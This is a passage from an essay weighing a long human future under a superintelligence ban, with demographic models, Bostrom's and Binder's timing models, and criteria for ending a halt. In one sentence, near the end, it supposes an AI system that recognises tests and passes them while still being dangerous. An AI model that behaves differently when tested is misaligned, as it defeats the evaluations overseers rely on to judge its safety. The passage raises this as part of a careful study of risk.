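and knowledge levels off at e^(*g*/*η*) times its starting level. With 2% growth and a population shrinking by 1% a year, roughly what 1.6 children per woman would produce, knowledge and income would end up about 7.4 times as high as today. If new ideas also become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, the increase could be much smaller. With one plausible value for that effect, income would not even double.

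Jones describes an outcome he calls the Empty Planet, in which living standards stop rising while the population keeps falling towards zero. He also finds that a society that waits too long to adopt better policies may be unable to escape this outcome, because too few people are left to restart growth.

Population decline would make a ban on superintelligence easier to enforce, because fewer researchers would improve algorithms more slowly. But in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, existential risk stops falling when technology stops advancing. A world with 43 million people would also have trouble running complicated industries and supplying inspectors to watch them. The decline isn't a stable state, though it would give people perhaps two centuries of relative comfort in which to reverse it.

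### When a minority becomes the majority

These projections assume that everyone has the same number of children. Suppose instead that 1% of the 10 billion belong to a group that grows by half each generation, which takes an average of about 3.2 children per woman, while everyone else has 1.6. The group's size relative to the rest is then multiplied by 1.5/0.76, or nearly 2, each generation:

(1/99) × (1.5/0.76)ⁿ = 1, so *n* ≈ 6.8

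The group becomes the majority in about seven generations, or 175 years. World population falls to about 3.1 billion along the way, then rises to about 6.4 billion after ten generations, when nine in ten people belong to the group.

Some groups have grown much faster than this. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a Protestant sect in North America whose women averaged nine children each in the mid-twentieth century. But their birth rate has since fallen by roughly half. Spears, Geruso and colleagues showed in a 2022 article in *Demography* that passing on a preference for large families does not guarantee long-term growth, because too many of the children may leave the group or its birth rate may fall below replacement.

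If a fifth of each generation left the fast-growing group and then had 1.6 children like the rest of the population, the group would take about 13 generations instead of seven to become the majority. If a third left, it would never grow.

Large families could therefore prevent depopulation, but the people of 2300 might have very different values from today's majority, even if nobody changed their mind. A ban on superintelligence could survive this shift. The Amish, who decide as a community which technologies to accept, might enforce a ban more willingly than most people would now, but a group that cared little about the outside world might neglect the inspections. Either way, today's majority would be wise to secure minority rights while it is still in charge, since its descendants may need them.

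### Fixed values or reliable correction

Population is an example of something people can't keep stable by fixing it in advance. If women had an average of 2.0 children for 10,000 years, or 400 generations, 10 billion people would dwindle to about 30. At 2.2 children, there would in theory be more than a billion billion. To keep the population within reasonable limits, people have to respond to changes in its size, making it easier to raise children when numbers are falling and relying on smaller families when they are rising.

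Institutions also seem to last longer when people can correct them. Constitutions that people can amend, for example, tend to survive longer, although the evidence doesn't prove that flexibility is the cause. The climate scientist Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process".

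But each generation might also relax the ban slightly, for reasons that seem sensible at the time, until someone can build a superintelligence. One response is to make a few rules much harder to change than others. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. It has lasted since 1949, though only because Germans have continued to want it to. The rules most worth protecting this way are the ban itself and those that let people correct mistakes, such as free speech, elections and independent inspections.

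Even a ban can lapse occasionally, as long as people restore it in time. Suppose enforcement has a 20% chance of breaking down each century. If every breakdown led to disaster, civilisation would have an 11% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If people restored enforcement in time after nine out of ten breakdowns, the chance would be 82%. If they could never restore it, they would have to reduce the chance of a breakdown to 2% a century to do equally well, and few human institutions have been that reliable.

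People could recover from a failure of enforcement more often if building a superintelligence took longer. If a violator needed years, even a slow and quarrelsome democracy might notice and change course in time, but it probably wouldn't if better algorithms had cut the time needed to a few weeks.

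## Deciding how long to wait

People who can restore a ban after a lapse can also choose to end it. Anyone who wants humanity to live without superintelligence therefore has to say whether they are refusing it for good or waiting for something. Waiting requires much less of institutions. A ban with a 90% chance of lasting 80 years would, at the same yearly risk of failure, have only a 27% chance of lasting 1,000. But someone has to decide what the wait is for and when it is over.

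### What people would do with the time

Ord's plan in *The Precipice*, which the forum post *What is existential security* quotes at length, has three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, then enters a "long reflection" in which people work out what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards tries to achieve it. The order makes sense because some choices are very hard to reverse, and a civilisation that is safe can take its time over them.

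The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped Ord promote the long reflection, now treats it as one version of a broader idea he calls viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes this as a stage at which society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that would be. MacAskill compares it to lost hikers climbing to higher ground to look around before they know where they should end up. He prefers aiming for viatopia to designing a utopia, since past utopias tend to look dreadful to later generations. He also prefers it to fixing urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive at once.

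MacAskill presents viatopia as a goal for society after superintelligence. He thinks the transition to superintelligence is already beginning and complains that almost nobody has described what should follow it. So he can't be counted as a supporter of a long human future without superintelligence, although much of his list of viatopia's features would suit one. The list includes very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and public debate in which better arguments win out over time, none of which obviously requires superintelligence.

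Two other items on the list, material abundance and keeping a wide variety of futures possible, fit a human world less well. It could have abundance only within its limits on energy and materials. A permanent ban closes off the largest option, so a human world could serve as a viatopia only if later generations could lift the ban. Without a superintelligence to advise them, their reflection might also take many generations, and the people who finished the debate might not share the values of those who began it.

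### What delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what humanity loses by delaying its expansion into space. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that contains our own. It has roughly 10¹³ stars, and with 10 billion people living around each, it could hold 10²³ people at a time. Every second of delay would then mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run simulated people, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

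This looks like an argument for hurrying, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses everything. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (A forum entry, *Astronomical waste*, notes that writers often use the phrase for the cost of extinction, though strictly it means the cost of delay.)

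Bostrom's argument gives people who want as many good lives as possible a strong reason to be patient, but an equally strong reason not to wait forever. In a 2013 paper he listed permanent stagnation as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe. He meant that humanity survives but never gets close to the maximum control over nature that physics allows. A peaceful world that lasted a million years could therefore count as a catastrophe, but waiting 500 years before deciding would not.

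### Bostrom's case for existing people

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and almost everyone now living will die within a century unless researchers learn to stop ageing.

He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded, he supposes, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if

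(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. This is only the point at which average life expectancy breaks even, and it depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added just 20 years to people's lives, the figure would be 33%.

The more useful question is when to launch. Suppose that people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The risk of disaster starts at *p*₀ and safety research lowers it at a rate *k*. If the launch comes after *t* years, people alive today can expect

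*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*))/*m*₁

more years of life. The first part counts the years they live before the launch. The second counts the years afterwards, for those who survive to see it, if it goes well. The table gives some of the waiting times that maximise *E*, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
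|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when safety research goes very well, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it goes very badly, because waiting achieves little. They are long when the research goes moderately well and the starting risk is high.

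Bostrom then makes the model more realistic by allowing that people may care less about distant years, expect life after superintelligence to be better, or be unwilling to risk the life they have for a much longer one. He finds that most waits remain modest, but the results vary widely for anyone who thinks the danger is high and progress is slow. With a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, and a 3% yearly discount on future life, the best wait is 93 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it drops to 44. Yudkowsky and Soares hold similar views, so Bostrom's model comes close to supporting the 80-year ban they suggest might be enough.

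In a later version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have an AGI to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After that it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, before slowing again. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months, and if it starts at 50%, about 16 months. If people could also control how fast AGI arrived, they would do best to develop it quickly and then pause.

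That advice depends on developers being able to stop when they are most tempted to continue. Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A 16-month pause would therefore probably need an agreement between rivals who are both close to superintelligence. Earlier limits on chips and training runs leave more time to catch a cheat, which is a good reason to accept slower safety research.

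### What the replies establish

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not, all things considered, endorse the view that only existing people matter, but thinks it could be one component of a more plausible view. Critics there reply that the choice of view settles the answer in advance, because if unborn people don't count and only AI can stop ageing, large gambles unsurprisingly look worthwhile.

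People who give weight to future generations can accept much longer waits. The trade-off between delay and risk in *Astronomical Waste* implies that even a 57-year delay would be trivial if it made the transition slightly safer. Bostrom answers, correctly, that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones. But governments also plan decades ahead for climate change and nuclear waste, and most people would object to a policy that lengthened their own lives by risking the end of humanity. How governments spend money also doesn't tell us how they ought to treat the risk of extinction.

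Another reply is that medicine could provide much of the benefit without superintelligence. One commenter complains that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but treats other ways of extending life as a side case. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait. In one of his scenarios, where AGI is already available and carries an 80% risk, the best pause is 6.3 years at today's death rates. It rises to 18 years if people stop ageing before the launch, or 34 if they also discount the future less.

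But ordinary medical progress would not change his conclusion. If tool AI helped raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 96%. It would fall to 50% if people could expect to live another 700 years. So this reply works well only if medicine can slow ageing dramatically, and nobody knows whether it can.

Consent is a more serious problem for the comparison with surgery. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects in the LessWrong discussion that the analysis ignores the patient's own preferences. People may want their children to survive them, or want to live in a world they understand, which a count of healthy years leaves out. Bostrom did consider concern for relatives, and argues that people who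 want to wait to protect their grandchildren are roughly balanced by people who want to hurry to save their grandparents.

Bostrom also accepts that no single date suits everyone, since people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch. But that may be a poor guide to what people want. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he has less time to wait than most. Consent can also count against a ban, because a dying person who would gladly take the risk has no way to do so. A failed launch is still the greater imposition, because it kills billions of people who never agreed to it, whereas a ban denies the dying person a possible cure.

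Some failures could also be worse than death. One commenter imagines a small group that controls an obedient superintelligence and keeps everyone else in servitude forever. Bostrom's calculation doesn't include such outcomes, and adding them would lower the level of risk worth accepting.

Finally, people who are content with a human world can deny that it would be a failure. If the population stayed at 3 billion and each person lived for 80 years, about 375 billion people would be born over 10,000 years, roughly three times as many as have ever been born. Bostrom calls such a future a catastrophe because it could have been much larger and better. Someone who judges a future by whether its people live well has no reason to agree. A better estimate of the risk from AI won't resolve this disagreement, which is about values, but the disagreement does affect what counts as success in any model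 of waiting.

### A simple model of waiting

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of building superintelligence too soon against the danger that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that the background risk is *h* a year, and that the transition carries a risk *r*(*T*) if people attempt it after waiting *T* years. The chance of success is then

*S* = exp(−*hT*)(1 − *r*(*T*))

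Suppose also that *r* starts at 20% and halves every 20 years. These numbers are assumptions, chosen only to show how the model works. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year reduces the transition risk by more than it costs in background risk. The best moment comes when

*r* = *h*/(*h* + *k*)

where *k* = ln 2/20, or about 0.035.

| Yearly background risk | Best wait | Transition risk by then | Chance of success |
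|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 122 years | 0.3% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 57 years | 2.8% | 92% |
| 0.3% | 27 years | 8% | 85% |
| 0.5% | 13 years | 13% | 82% |
| Above about 0.9% | None | 20% | At most 80% |

A yearly risk of 0.1% is close to Ord's estimate for all dangers other than AI. At that level, waiting 57 years raises the chance of success from 80% to 92%. The date doesn't have to be exact, since launching 20 years too early or too late lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point.

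The background risk must include the chance that the ban fails. Suppose other dangers add up to 0.1% a year, the ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, and half of all failures end in disaster. The best wait then falls from 57 years to about 12, and the chance of success is only about 82%. A weak ban therefore gives people little reason to wait, even if safety research is going well.

Researchers may also make slower progress than the model assumes. With a background risk of 0.1%, the best wait rises to 79 years if *r* takes 50 years to halve, then falls to 67 if it takes 100. If it takes more than about 170 years, it is better not to wait at all. Bostrom found the same pattern.

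If *r* stops falling, it no longer gives a reason to wait. For example, if it reaches 10% after 20 years and stays there, people who intend to build superintelligence eventually should do so at year 20, with an 88% chance of success. In Binder's analysis, a background risk that never falls below some fixed level makes eventual extinction certain, so even a gamble with very poor odds is better than waiting forever.

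That conclusion changes if the background risk keeps falling. Suppose it starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century. A civilisation that never builds superintelligence then has an 87% chance of lasting indefinitely. If people value that outcome as much as a successful transition, permanent refusal is better than a transition whose risk stays at 20%. But if the transition risk halves every 20 years, the best plan is to wait about 70 years and then go ahead, which gives a 93% chance of success. Someone who prefers a lasting human world without superintelligence would be disappointed by that plan even if nothing went wrong.

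The model so far leaves out the people who die during the wait. At today's rate, about 3.5 billion people would die in 57 years. On Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years, a person alive now has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the only aim were for that person to live to see a successful transition, *h* would rise by 2.5 percentage points. This would put it far above 0.9%, so any wait would be too long.

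Many people would want to give weight to both that aim and humanity's survival. The table does so for a background risk of 0.1%, treating the two as equally valuable if fully achieved.

| Weight on people alive now reaching the transition | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 57 years |
| 10% | 37 years |
| 25% | 7 years |
| Above about 31% | None |

Modest differences in moral outlook can therefore matter as much as large differences in the estimated danger. The table also assumes that a successful superintelligence would stop most deaths and that nothing else would. If medicine could do that first, people alive today would lose much less by waiting.

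Binder's model also implies that safety research could lead a government to launch too early, because each government may use its own value of *h*. A government that fears losing a war might put the background risk at 0.5% a year and accept a transition risk of 13%, while humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the transition risk was below 3%. If researchers published a technique that cut this risk from 15% to 12%, that government might launch decades too early. Anyone who shares safety research during a halt therefore has a strong interest in making sure the halt holds.

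### When the wait should end

Proposals for a halt suggest several conditions for ending it. The table shows how people might judge whether each one has been met.

| Condition for ending the halt | Evidence that it has been met | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period, such as ControlAI's 20 years | The date | Researchers may not be ready |
| Broad scientific agreement that alignment methods would work | Repeated surveys of independent experts, and years of correct predictions about weaker systems | Experts can agree and be wrong |
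| Strong public support | Referendums or regular polls in many countries | Opinion can change quickly, and voters depend on the experts |
| Good results in safety tests | A pass mark that outside testers set in advance | A system may behave differently when it matters |
| Much more capable researchers, as Yudkowsky and Soares want | Solutions to problems that defeated earlier researchers | Takes decades |
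| Existential security and a completed long reflection | Low background risk for generations, and wide agreement on what to do next | Has no obvious end |
| Transition risk below the level in the waiting model | Estimates of both risks and of the rate of progress | Nobody can measure the transition risk directly |

Most of these conditions would work better in combination, because public support means little if voters don't know what experts think, and expert agreement doesn't give anyone the right to take the risk for everyone. A fixed waiting period is useful mainly because it sets a date for reviewing the evidence.

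Bostrom models how developers could use test results, rather than a fixed date, to decide when to launch. He assumes that a system's true risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and that the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Developers launch if enough tests go well and otherwise wait. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. Testing increases the expected benefits in both scenarios.

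These tests are crude, and Bostrom notes that they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. More tests would help, but showing that a risk is low takes very many. A system with a 3% chance of failing each time would still pass 100 tests in a row about 5% of the time. That figure holds only if the tests resemble a real launch. A system that can recognise a test might pass all of them and still be dangerous, so testers would need to understand why it behaves as it does.

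A halt could also continue long after it should have ended. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who always intends to get in a minute from now. Even if every individual is consistent over time, the people in charge at any given time may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors will have their own reasons for delay. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but a tightly enforced international ban would remove the competition. Of the pauses he considers, one enforced by such a ban is the most likely to become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

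The rules for renewing the halt therefore matter as much as the conditions for ending it. If governments have to vote every 20 years to continue the halt, one political crisis could end it by accident, but if they have to vote to end it, it could last through inertia. A reasonable compromise would keep the halt in force by default but require a public review every 20 years, using tests and pass marks published at the previous review. At each review, governments should also state what will happen if the conditions are never met. In that case, some people would want to make the halt permanent and others would risk building superintelligence. Both groups can support the same halt for a long time, but they should know from the start that they disagree about how it ends.
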